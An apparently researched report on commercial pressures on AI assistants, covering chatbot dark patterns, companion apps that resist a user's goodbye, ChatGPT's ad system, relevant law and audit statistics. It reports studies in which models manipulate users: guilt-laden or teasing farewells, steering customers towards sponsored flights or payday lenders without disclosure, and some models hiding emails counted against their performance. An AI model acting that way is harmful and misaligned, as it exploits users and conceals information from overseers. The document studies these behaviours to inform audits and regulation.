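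Recognising a tactic may not protect people from it. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used scripted dark patterns. A cartoon dog warned some of them, either before they started or when a classifier detected a dark pattern. Without warnings, participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A simple warning when a dark pattern was detected reduced this to 53.7%. Warnings given beforehand made no significant difference, and neither did warnings that required a written response.

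Four fifths of participants flagged none of the manipulative messages. Participants flagged sycophantic messages 4% of the time but followed the accompanying recommendations 77% of the time. The experiment is better evidence about the effect of the warnings than about the effect of the dark patterns. Every group saw the patterns, so the results don't show how often people would have followed the same recommendations from a neutral chatbot.

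### Delaying a goodbye

Companion apps offer a clearer test of retention, because their users often say they are leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations across three sets of chat logs, and in more than half of very long conversations.

They then tested how six companion apps respond to a goodbye. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a scripted goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies by hand. A reply counted as manipulative if, for example, it complained that the user was leaving too soon, pleaded emotional need, tempted the user with a secret or ignored the goodbye.

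| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's figure of 37% is the average of the first five apps. It leaves out Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, which the researchers included for contrast. The abstract describes the 1,200 goodbyes as "real", but only the apps' replies were. De Freitas and colleagues think Flourish's result supports the idea that a company's aims influence how its app behaves. That is plausible, but one app is weak evidence. Chai's result also fits the idea poorly, because it had the lowest rate of the five even though its developers had openly selected responses to keep people talking. On some of these apps, users create characters that play dramatic roles, so a clingy goodbye may come more from romantic fiction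 than from a retention target.

An experiment with 1,161 American adults tested whether such replies work. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further time |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
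| Hint at something left to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Pretend to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Demand an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Complain that the user is leaving early | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Plead that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

All five tactics delayed people from leaving. Curiosity explained the delay for the hint, and anger led people to write more messages after every tactic. Enjoyment and guilt did not explain the effect. In a sample of those who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to go, and many were being polite. In a second experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

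The participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, not because they needed to leave. Someone who really needs to leave might be harder to delay. The experiment also measured how many minutes people stayed, but not whether they would come back the next day.

A further study addressed that question indirectly. Its 1,137 participants each saw one of the replies and rated, among other things, their intention to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, this averaged 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the plea and 74 after the pretended grab. After the hint it was 43, about the same as after the neutral farewell, so the most effective tactic did not seem to drive users away. If real users react the same way, a company that tests for retention would probably drop the plea and keep the hint. ChatGPT's teasers in March 2026 used the same kind of hook.

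### What the law covers

The largest American case about dark patterns concerned buttons and menus. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon for signing people up to Prime, its paid membership, without their clear consent and for making it hard to cancel. Amazon's staff had nicknamed the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. In September 2025, a few days into the trial, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing.

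The FTC relied partly on a law about online subscriptions, which requires clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to cancel. This could apply to a chatbot that talks a customer into a renewing subscription without stating the price, or that answers every request to cancel with another question. It wouldn't stop a companion app from delaying a user's goodbye, since no subscription is involved. The FTC's broader power over unfair and deceptive practices covers statements in any medium and doesn't require proof that a company meant to deceive anyone. But the FTC must show that a deceptive statement was likely to affect consumers' decisions, or that an unfair practice caused substantial harm they could not reasonably avoid. A few extra minutes of chat may not count as substantial harm. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies with companion-style chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta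 and Character.AI, to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement.

In the European Union, Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing or operating interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The wording covers effects as well as intentions. However, the Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' information to the public, so an assistant that answers one person in private does not clearly qualify. Meta's AI characters on Instagram are more likely to be covered because they are part of a platform. Article 25 also does not apply to practices covered by the EU's older directive on unfair commercial practices. That directive covers how businesses treat consumers in any medium, so it may already apply to an assistant's sales talk.

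The EU's AI Act is the law that applies most directly to generated text. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour. The technique must impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm. According to the Act's preamble, the provider need not have intended the harm. A company could still argue that behaviour that emerged from training was not "purposefully" manipulative. The requirement of significant harm probably excludes most closing questions and curiosity hooks. An assistant that praised a user for giving up essential medication would be much closer to breaching the ban.

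The Digital Fairness Act is meant to close some of the gaps in EU consumer law, including those on dark patterns and addictive design. The European Commission consulted the public on it in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text before it could become law. If the final law covers only interface design, companies could argue that it doesn't apply to text their models generate. A law that covers commercial practices according to their effects could apply to a flattering answer even if nobody designed it.

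## Advertising and disclosure

Advertising is the commercial influence users can see most easily, and the one companies have made the most promises about. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. ChatGPT had 20,000 advertisers in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

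### How ChatGPT chooses and places an ad

According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ads go to logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the US. The more expensive plans have no ads, and free users can opt out if they accept fewer messages a day. During the test, OpenAI excluded users who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted were under 18, and kept ads away from topics such as health, mental health and politics. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), in October the company still described checks that keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable or sensitive conversations. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), an outside analysis, examines who sees the ads in practice.

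OpenAI matches ads to the current conversation and, unless the user turns personalisation off, to past chats and past reactions to ads. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the process:

1. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and looks for ads that match.
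2. A language model trained for the purpose reads the chat and nominates candidates.
3. Filters check each candidate's relevance and likely engagement, the advertiser's budget and targeting, and OpenAI's policies.
4. An auction picks the winner and sets the price.
5. A last check can drop an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late.

ChatGPT then shows the ad below its reply, with a neutral introduction that another model has written.

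The auction weighs relevance as well as money, according to Qiu and Mei, who call it a relevance-weighted second-price auction. In the usual form of such an auction, each advertiser's bid b is multiplied by a relevance score q. The highest product wins, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up:

price = b₂q₂ / q₁

Suppose someone asks for a recipe. A meal-kit company bids $2 a click with a relevance of 0.9, and a car insurer bids $5 with a relevance of 0.2. Multiplying bid by relevance gives the meal-kit company a score of 1.8 and the insurer 1.0. The meal-kit company wins and pays about $1.11 a click, the price at which its score would equal the insurer's.

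ChatGPT's ads run on services, models and code separate from those that write its answers, which makes it hard for an advertiser's bid to affect an answer. But this separation applies only while ChatGPT is answering. It doesn't determine which conversations OpenAI trains on or which version of the model it releases.

Ad formats now go beyond a link under the answer. In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks an ad chat with an agent the advertiser pays for (OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*). In October it introduced picture ads, which appear while ChatGPT is generating an image (OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). OpenAI has also signed deals with two advertising technology firms to fill unused ad space, according to three people familiar with the deals (The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic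 to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*).

### What the rivals do

Qiu and Mei compared what the main companies said officially about their assistants as of May 2026:

| Product | Advertising |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, chosen from the whole session, with a sentence explaining the connection |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and in some countries inside the summary, drawn from Google's existing ad campaigns |
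| Meta AI | No disclosed paid placement in chats, but Meta may use the chats to choose ads on its other services |
| Perplexity | Product cards and direct purchases, but sellers cannot pay to appear |
| Claude | None |

In January 2026, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, which is separate from AI Overviews (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). In May, Qiu and Mei found no official description of ads in the app.

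None of these companies says it lets advertisers pay to change the wording of an answer. But academic researchers have designed auctions in which advertisers bid on individual words or passages of the generated text.

### Ads can matter without changing an answer

Sponsors can pay for an assistant to mention their products more favorably. Advertising revenue can also change which conversations the company behind the assistant wants more of, even if no advertiser ever influences a reply.

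Let nₖ be the number of messages about topic k, aₖ the ad income from each and c the cost of answering one. The profit from an advertising tier is

Σₖ nₖ(aₖ − c)

Suppose each message on an ad-supported tier costs one cent, shopping messages bring in five cents each and other messages bring in nothing. If 200 of every 1,000 messages are about shopping, the tier earns $10 and costs $10. If a new version of the model offers to compare products more often, and shopping rises to 250 messages, the tier earns $12.50 and makes a profit of $2.50. A company that looked at revenue when choosing between versions would prefer the new one, even if every comparison were fair.

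OpenAI excludes ads from sensitive topics. If that exclusion covers a conversation about loneliness, advertising gives OpenAI no direct reason to prolong it, although the same person may come back later to shop. Meta's policy creates a different incentive, because a chat without ads can still be valuable for what it reveals about the user.

There is no public evidence that any company selects models for the number of shopping conversations they generate. But advertising gives companies a new incentive to do so, even if they keep ads out of the answers.

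### Experiments with a sponsor in the instructions

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) tested the more direct influence on 23 models from seven families. Each model acted as a booking assistant for a travel site that earned commission from certain airlines. The system prompt suggested favouring these airlines but did not require it, so the model had to decide how strongly to favour them. When a customer asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or one at about half the price from an airline that paid no commission. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial so that a model's bias towards particular airlines would not distort the results.

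Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In a second test, the customer asked to book a specific unsponsored flight, and the researchers checked whether the model brought up a sponsored flight and how it described that flight.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Praised the sponsored alternative more, if mentioned | Did not disclose the sponsorship, if mentioned |
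|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1 Fast | 83% | 93–97% | 35–38% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 53–77% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 18–51% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 3–34% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 0–4% | 95–100% |

The ranges cover different customers and reasoning settings. Claude promoted the sponsor least of the five models but almost never disclosed the sponsorship, while Grok promoted it most and disclosed it most. Testing only one of these behaviours would therefore give a misleading idea of how well a model treats its users. The models influenced the choice through emphasis and omission, which are harder to catch with a fact-check than false statements. None of them misstated facts such as the price or duration of a flight.

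Models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64.1%) than to those who seemed poor (48.6%). Well-off customers get nothing in return for the higher fare, though one could defend the difference because they lose less by overpaying. In a harsher test, users asked for help with money troubles and the sponsors were payday lenders. GPT-5.1 recommended a payday lender 71% of the time.

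Most models recommended the sponsor less when told to serve only the customer, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it in more than 90% of trials. The instruction's mention of the conflict of interest may have drawn attention to the sponsor, though the experiment can't confirm that.

It isn't surprising that a model follows an operator's suggestion, and a human travel agent on commission might do the same. The results are most worrying where shops and booking sites build their own assistants on these models. They have little bearing on ChatGPT's current ads, since OpenAI says the model writing the answer has no sponsor to favour, but they are more relevant to Sponsored Agents, where the advertiser pays for the whole conversation.

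### How robust the effect is

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten open models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They also tried adding a short request to the customer's message:

| Added request | Sponsored flight recommended, open models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
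| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last request nearly eliminated the effect, but the paper's title overstates the table's role. The request also told the model to choose the cheapest flight, and that instruction alone produced most of the reduction. Customers who care about price can protect themselves this way, but it is harder for those who want a good mattress or a trustworthy lawyer and don't know what to ask for. People also have to suspect a problem before they add such a request.

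Maier and colleagues did not try the requests on the payday-loan task, where protection matters most. The open models named a lender or payday loans in 95.8% of trials on that task, and the OpenAI models did so in every trial. These counts come from a keyword search, so they include any reply that mentioned a lender to warn against it. The researchers read 30 replies and found that this was rare, but 30 is a small sample.

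The exact percentages in the replication also depend heavily on which model judges the replies. On the same replies from the open models, the rate of sponsored recommendations was 47% with GPT-4o as the judge, 65% with an open model and 71% with GPT-4o-mini. Maier and colleagues cite a close match between their regression intercept for GPT-3.5 (0.81) and the original (0.86), but the two numbers may not be on the same scale. Theirs is a log-odds, while the original intercepts all lie between 0 and 1 and look like probabilities. The raw rates are better evidence than this match that the effect is real.

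### Models respond to requests more than to money

In tests by Maier and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed a request to favour sponsors, but the size of the site's commission had little effect on how often it did so. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most seven percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points.

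Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, found something similar without any sponsors. They ran six models through 13,590 scenarios and varied how much they told the model it would gain by succeeding. In a sales task, a buyer asked factual questions about a product that might have defects. Stronger stated incentives barely changed how often the models misled the buyer, and product quality mattered far more. In a bargaining task, where the model could lose points by lying about an item's value, the incentive had the largest effect of anything the researchers varied. The average strength of the incentive effect was 0.25 in bargaining and 0.01 in sales, on the paper's standardised scale.

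Some results differed from the averages. In one task, the model sorted a product manager's email under instructions that counted messages on a certain topic, such as billing complaints, against the model's performance. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 hid more of these messages as the incentive grew stronger, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 hardly changed their behavior.

These findings are consistent with Wu and colleagues' results if one distinguishes a request from a reason. "Favour these airlines" tells a model what to do, while "the company earns more from these airlines" leaves the model to infer what to do. Zaman and colleagues conclude that developers need to change the reward or the task itself to shape behaviour reliably. This is an inference, since they did not train any models, but the experiments on reward models described earlier support it. A line about revenue in a system prompt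 may therefore affect behaviour less than a revenue-related signal in training, even though outsiders can find the line much more easily.

### Do people notice, and do labels help?

Qiu and Mei review experiments in which researchers wove ads into a chatbot's answers. Users often failed to notice the ads, and sometimes rated answers with ads at least as helpful as answers without them. Models trained to detect inserted ads can do better than people, and have identified them with high accuracy, though only when the ad was a distinct piece of text.

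*LLMAdBench*, by Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), provides more detailed evidence on where an ad should go. The researchers inserted the same short ad into 258 conversations, placing it before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Annotators compared the versions in pairs, once with the ad labelled as sponsored and once without the label, and made 18,576 judgements. They tended to dislike the placements that made the ad easiest to see. When the ad was labelled, their preference moved towards the end of the answer, where ChatGPT puts its ads.

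Advertisers and users want different things, because an ad that bothers nobody may also go unread. The annotators knew that each answer contained an ad, so the study doesn't show whether they would have spotted an unlabelled one. It also measured what people liked, and people may like a hidden ad because they don't recognise it.

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed the ads, but it published no figures. Few dismissals could mean that people find the ads useful or that they scroll past without looking.

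Even a label that people notice may not be enough to protect them. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' trip-planning experiment, people still followed more than half of the manipulative recommendations after a warning.

### What companies have promised

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) lists five principles: advertising should support the company's mission, ads should not influence answers, advertisers should not see conversations, users should have control, and OpenAI should put trust ahead of revenue. Under the last principle, OpenAI writes, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It also promises to always offer a way to use ChatGPT without ads.

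The promise about time spent does not cover return visits, the number of messages or the share of conversations about shopping. OpenAI tracks return visits closely, and a company can keep this promise and still select for all three.

Versions of OpenAI's Model Spec from 2025 also told the assistant not to adopt revenue or upselling for OpenAI as a goal. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026, so the current wording may differ. Such a rule helps against a model concluding that it should promote its maker's products. It does not constrain the people who choose between models, who can still pick a model because it brings in more revenue in a release test, even if the model does not have revenue as a goal.

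Anthropic says that Claude will stay free of ads. According to Qiu and Mei, the pledge rules out sponsored links beside conversations, advertisers' influence on answers, and product placements that the user didn't ask for. The pledge removes advertising's effect on which conversations the company wants, whereas OpenAI's principles do not. It leaves the incentives of subscriptions and metered billing in place, and the ban on placements covers third parties' products, not Anthropic's own upgrades. Another company can also still build a sponsored assistant on the same model, as Wu and colleagues did for their experiment.

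### What the law requires

In the United States, the FTC can act against undisclosed advertising as a deceptive practice. Wu and colleagues note that the FTC treats a ranking as deceptive if it looks objective but depends on undisclosed payments. In 2020, the agency settled with LendEDU, a loan-comparison site it had accused of selling places in its rankings. An assistant that recommended a sponsor's flight without disclosing the sponsorship would raise a similar concern. Hiding an important detail such as the price can also break the law.

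Several overlapping European Union rules cover advertising disclosure. The E-Commerce Directive requires businesses to make commercial messages recognisable and to identify who is behind them. The directive on unfair commercial practices forbids search results that conceal paid placement. The Digital Services Act goes further, requiring online platforms to tell users who paid for an ad and why they are seeing it. But it is unclear whether an assistant that answers people in private counts as a platform, and so whether this requirement or the Act's rule on dark patterns applies to it.

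American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. Since January 2026, California has required their operators to say that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. New York has required similar notices for both adults and minors since November 2025. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots requires a chatbot to identify any ad as an ad, and forbids the company from using what people say in a session to choose ads for them.

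Most of these companion laws require operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but not what its developers trained it to do. An early version of the California bill would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other encouragement to use a companion more, but legislators removed this before the bill passed. Under the version that passed, operators would not have to tell users if developers had selected the companion's replies for keeping people in the conversation.

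### The argument over ad funding

OpenAI defends advertising mainly by saying that it pays for people who can't or won't subscribe, and helps keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week. Without ads, the company would have to charge more of its users, tighten free limits or lose more money on each user. OpenAI also argues that ads let small businesses reach customers who would not otherwise have heard of them, and someone comparing products may be glad of another option.

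Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, found the first ads harmless enough but expected them to follow the path of Google's and Facebook's ads, which also started with modest, clearly separated formats. Battelle noted that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats, objectives and buying models. Eight months later it had added sponsored agents and picture ads, so the prediction about formats was right. OpenAI has so far kept the ads labeled and separate from the answer.

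*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users can trust a model to put accuracy before profit if a company trains it to earn advertising revenue. It also casts doubt on whether a model can reliably recognise sensitive topics among billions of personal questions. OpenAI denies that ads influence answers, and its separate ad system makes the denial credible for any particular reply. The concern about training is harder to settle because it depends on which metrics OpenAI uses to choose training data and model versions.

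One advantage of ads over other ways of making money is that users can see them, dismiss them and complain about them. Subscriptions reward habits in an assistant that keep people paying, but those habits carry no label.

### Why a label cannot show what training did

A disclosure label works when it can be attached to something specific. Qiu and Mei distinguish four levels of commercial influence: an assistant can mention a product, frame a subject favourably, steer a user towards some action, or gradually change what the user wants. Only a product mention has an obvious place for a label; a favourable framing, for example, may consist of what the assistant left out.

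Commercial influence through training is even harder to trace to particular answers. Suppose an assistant suggests a purchase in 10% of its answers, and the company then releases a version that does better on revenue and suggests one in 12%. Out of every 1,000 answers, 120 now suggest a purchase, but about 100 of those would have done so anyway. Nobody, including the company, can tell which 20 are new. Labelling all 120 as commercially influenced would be wrong for about 100 of them, while labelling none would leave the increase undisclosed.

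When revenue influences which version of a model a company releases, the company can disclose this accurately only by describing the model as a whole. For instance, it could state that the new version suggests purchases a fifth more often than the last one and that it chose the version partly for its revenue. This disclosure belongs in a document about the release rather than under individual answers.

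### Disclosing signals and metrics

Two EU laws already require some disclosure. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms of service. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the official template includes a field for whether that data contains users' interactions. Neither disclosure would reveal that a company filtered its training data to keep only the conversations that users continued, or how much weight it gave to a thumbs-up.

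In 2022 Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues proposed something closer, which they called "reward reports". Developers of a system that learns from feedback would record what it optimises, why they chose that goal and how they measure success, and would update the record as the system changed. For an assistant, a developer could disclose several things:

| Disclosure | What it would reveal | What it would miss |
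|---|---|---|
| Training signals and their weights | Whether replies, hearts or return visits affected the reward | Selection among finished versions |
| Metrics used to choose a release | Whether a version won because people came back or spent more | Why people did so |
| Measured changes in behaviour | Whether the assistant flatters, asks questions or suggests purchases more often | Whether a commercial metric was the cause |

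OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how disclosing training signals and disclosing release metrics would complement each other. The first would have revealed the new approval signal, and the second the rise in users returning daily. A reader who saw both would have had good reason to ask for a test for flattery, even though neither disclosure would have mentioned it.

Release metrics look like the most useful single disclosure about commercial influence. They cover the combined effect of data, rewards and defaults, and a company already has the numbers when it decides whether to release a model. A long list of training signals can still omit the choice that mattered. Such a list is also easier to misread, because a signal with a small weight can have a large effect, as hearts did in Meta AI.

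Companies have reasonable objections to disclosing their metrics. Rivals could copy a successful formula, and sellers might fake purchases if they learned that completed purchases count as a sign of quality. A company might also publish a vague name, such as "satisfaction", for a metric that mostly counts return visits. Exact definitions would prevent this but make the metric easier to manipulate. One compromise is to publish the kind of metric and the size of the change, and give the formula only to a regulator or auditor, who would need the company's records anyway to check that the disclosure was true.

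Meta's researchers have already published more than most proposals ask for, including the weight they gave to hearts and the engagement results of successive character models. But they published it later, in research papers, so people could not use the information while chatting with those models. If the company disclosed these figures with each release, along with the same figures for the finalists it rejected, readers could see what it had given up for a higher return rate.

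## What outside tests can detect

Companies rarely publish the metrics they used to choose a model, so anyone who suspects commercial influence usually has to look for it in the assistant's behaviour. An outside audit uses only what a customer or researcher can see. It can show quite precisely that two versions of an assistant behave differently, but seldom why.

### Comparing prompts, plans and dates

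The easiest test to run uses pairs of prompts that differ in one commercial detail. For example, an auditor could ask ChatGPT for help cancelling a subscription, naming ChatGPT Plus in half the conversations and Claude Pro in the other half. If ChatGPT argues against cancelling more often in the first half, and chance can't explain the gap, the name must be causing it. Training that favoured keeping customers could explain this effect, but ChatGPT may also just have more information about its own plan. The self-preference tests described earlier have the same problem. Paired prompts also can't reveal a habit that appears regardless of what the prompt mentions.

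An auditor can also compare the ChatGPT plans that carry ads with the more expensive ones that don't, but the plans differ in models, memory and usage limits, any of which could change the answers. The free plan allows a cleaner comparison, because its users can turn ads off in return for a lower message limit. An auditor could open 40 free accounts, turn ads off in a random half and send every account the same prompts, stopping well before either message limit. This would test OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence answers. Logged-out users would make a poor ad-free group, since AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Have Begun Showing Up For Logged-Out Users* found that some of them now see ads.

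Comparing the app with the API helps to separate the model from what the company adds around it, such as a system prompt, memory and routing. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that the API carries no ads. The researcher who traced ChatGPT's teasers to its system prompt used similar reasoning, because the models produced no teasers without one. But the app and the API may not be running the same model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that ChatGPT's default model changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025, while GPT-4o was not deprecated in the API until February 2026.

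Sending the same prompts every week shows when an assistant's behaviour changes, but anything the company altered in the meantime could be the cause. *ChatGPT changed their algorithm 46 days before announcing ads*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, examined 206,412 ChatGPT responses. The average number of citations rose from 5.7 to 10.4 from 1 December 2025, which the agency called a "smoking gun" for preparations for advertising. The increase is probably real, but OpenAI also released GPT-5.2 and removed the router for free users that December, and ChatGPT may just have been searching the web more. Running the same questions on other assistants, or asking questions that no advertiser would pay for, would help to separate these explanations.

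### How many conversations a test needs

Assistants vary their answers to the same prompt, so a small test can easily mistake chance for a difference. If p₁ and p₂ are the true rates of some behaviour in two groups, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

conversations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. For unneeded closing questions, the formula gives:

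| Rates to tell apart | Conversations per group |
|---|---|
| 30% and 40% | 350 |
| 30% and 35% | 1,370 |
| 30% and 32% | 8,400 |
| 30% and 31% | 33,000 |

Commercial selection may change an assistant in steps too small for most audits to detect. In the earlier example of a release test, choosing the version with the most returning users raised flattery from 20% to 23% of answers. Detecting that increase would take about 2,900 conversations with each version. After five such releases, flattery reached 35%, and about 135 conversations each with the first and last versions would be enough to detect the change. An auditor with a modest budget is therefore better off comparing versions a year apart than testing every release, although more will have changed between them.

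Errors in judging the answers increase the number of conversations a test needs. If the judge misclassifies a tenth of the answers with a closing question and a tenth of those without, true rates of 30% and 35% look like 34% and 38%, and the test needs about 2,250 conversations per group. Maier and colleagues warn more generally that small choices in how researchers implement a test can change the results a lot.

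The formula also assumes independent conversations, and ten answers to one prompt are less informative than single answers to ten prompts. With m answers per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Ten answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 would raise 1,370 to about 5,100. Using the same prompts in both groups offsets much of this increase. Auditors should also decide in advance which behaviours to compare, because testing 20 unrelated behaviours at the 5% level carries a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

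Large samples are fairly cheap to collect through an API. At one cent each, the 66,000 conversations needed to tell a rate of 30% from one of 31% would cost $660. Collecting them in the app is harder. If each account could send 40 messages a day, 55 accounts would need 30 days, even with only one message per conversation. The labour involved is falling, though. Maier and colleagues used AI agents to reproduce an earlier study, and say this cuts weeks of re-implementation to hours.

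### Following a rollout from country to country

A company often introduces ads or a new plan in some countries before others. An auditor can then compare the change in answers where it arrived with the change elsewhere over the same period:

effect = (after − before, where ads arrived) − (after − before, elsewhere)

Suppose ChatGPT suggests a purchase in 10% of answers in every country. Ads then start in some countries, and a month later the rate is 13% there and 12% elsewhere. The rate rose by two percentage points in countries without ads, so the estimated effect of ads is the remaining one point. A before-and-after comparison of only the countries with ads would give an estimate of three points.

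This design needs more data because it combines four measured rates instead of two. If the rate rises from 30% to 35% in the countries with ads and stays at 30% elsewhere, detecting the rise takes about 2,700 conversations for each of the four rates, or 10,800 in total.

ChatGPT's ads spread in stages that suit outside testing. AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* reports that the test at the US launch included only some eligible users. Search Engine Land reported the extension to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and Evertune's *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising* later described an expansion to 31 European countries, with India to follow. Google's AI Overviews offer a second opportunity for testing, since Maier and colleagues report that ads there reached eleven more countries between May and December 2025.

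No published study seems to have used either rollout to test whether the answers changed. Such a study is getting harder to do for ChatGPT, because ads already run in 89 countries and nobody can go back to collect answers from before they arrived. Marketing firms may have some of those earlier answers. Evertune reviewed about 2 million ChatGPT responses to 3,850 prompts from 22 July to 19 August. Those responses could be useful if the firm recorded the country and sent the same prompts before and after ads arrived there.

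The comparison assumes that, without ads, answers in the two groups of countries would have changed by the same amount. An auditor can check whether they changed by similar amounts before the ads launched, but another feature might still launch in the same countries as the ads. More seriously, the design can detect only effects confined to countries with ads. If advertising revenue led OpenAI to choose a different model and release it worldwide, answers would change everywhere at once and the estimated effect would be zero.

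### Test accounts and the audit of ChatGPT's ads

Automated test accounts, often called sock puppets, let researchers vary who the user appears to be. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) describes an audit of TikTok in December 2025 that paired accounts aged 16–17 with accounts aged 20–21. The researchers controlled for features such as gender, location and time of activity, and spent a day giving the new accounts interests before collecting data. A difference between such accounts should come from the feature the researchers varied, provided the software running them behaves the same way in each.

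Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa used this method to audit ChatGPT's ads in *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*. Friedler and colleagues discussed the work in their October article. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the team created 91 accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, based on neighbourhood characteristics. From 335 prompts and more than 127,000 conversations, they collected 3,602 ads by 191 advertisers.

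Accounts from lower-income neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of an ad by 0.98, so a difference of $50,000 lowers the odds by about 64% (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). If accounts from a neighbourhood with a median income of $50,000 saw ads in 4% of conversations, accounts from one with a median income of $100,000 would see them in about 1.5%. Because the published ratio is rounded, the fall in the odds could be anywhere from 53% to 72%.

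The audit found no significant relationship between race and ads, but the researchers caution that their sample was too small for this result to be conclusive. Income and race varied only between accounts, so the effective sample size for these questions is closer to the 91 accounts than to the 127,000 conversations.

The researchers do not conclude that OpenAI targets poorer people. The accounts may have had different kinds of conversations, or advertisers may have chosen their audiences. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026) describes tests by the news site 404 Media, which found that advertisers can upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs and target the matching users. Advertisers can show ads to the people on a list only if it has at least 25,000 matches. Invented accounts are unlikely to be on a shop's customer list, so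 an audit like this would probably miss such targeting. Evertune reports that advertisers can also target by location, which could have produced an income pattern if that option existed when the audit ran.

Varying a different sign of income, such as the price of the user's device, would help to test these explanations. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) examines how device price affects the ads on TikTok. If ChatGPT's ads varied with neighbourhood but not with device price, location targeting would be a more likely explanation than an estimate of the user's wealth.

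The audit also found the ads clearly separated from ChatGPT's answers, as OpenAI had promised. It did not test whether the answers had changed.

### Evidence from users' posts and chats

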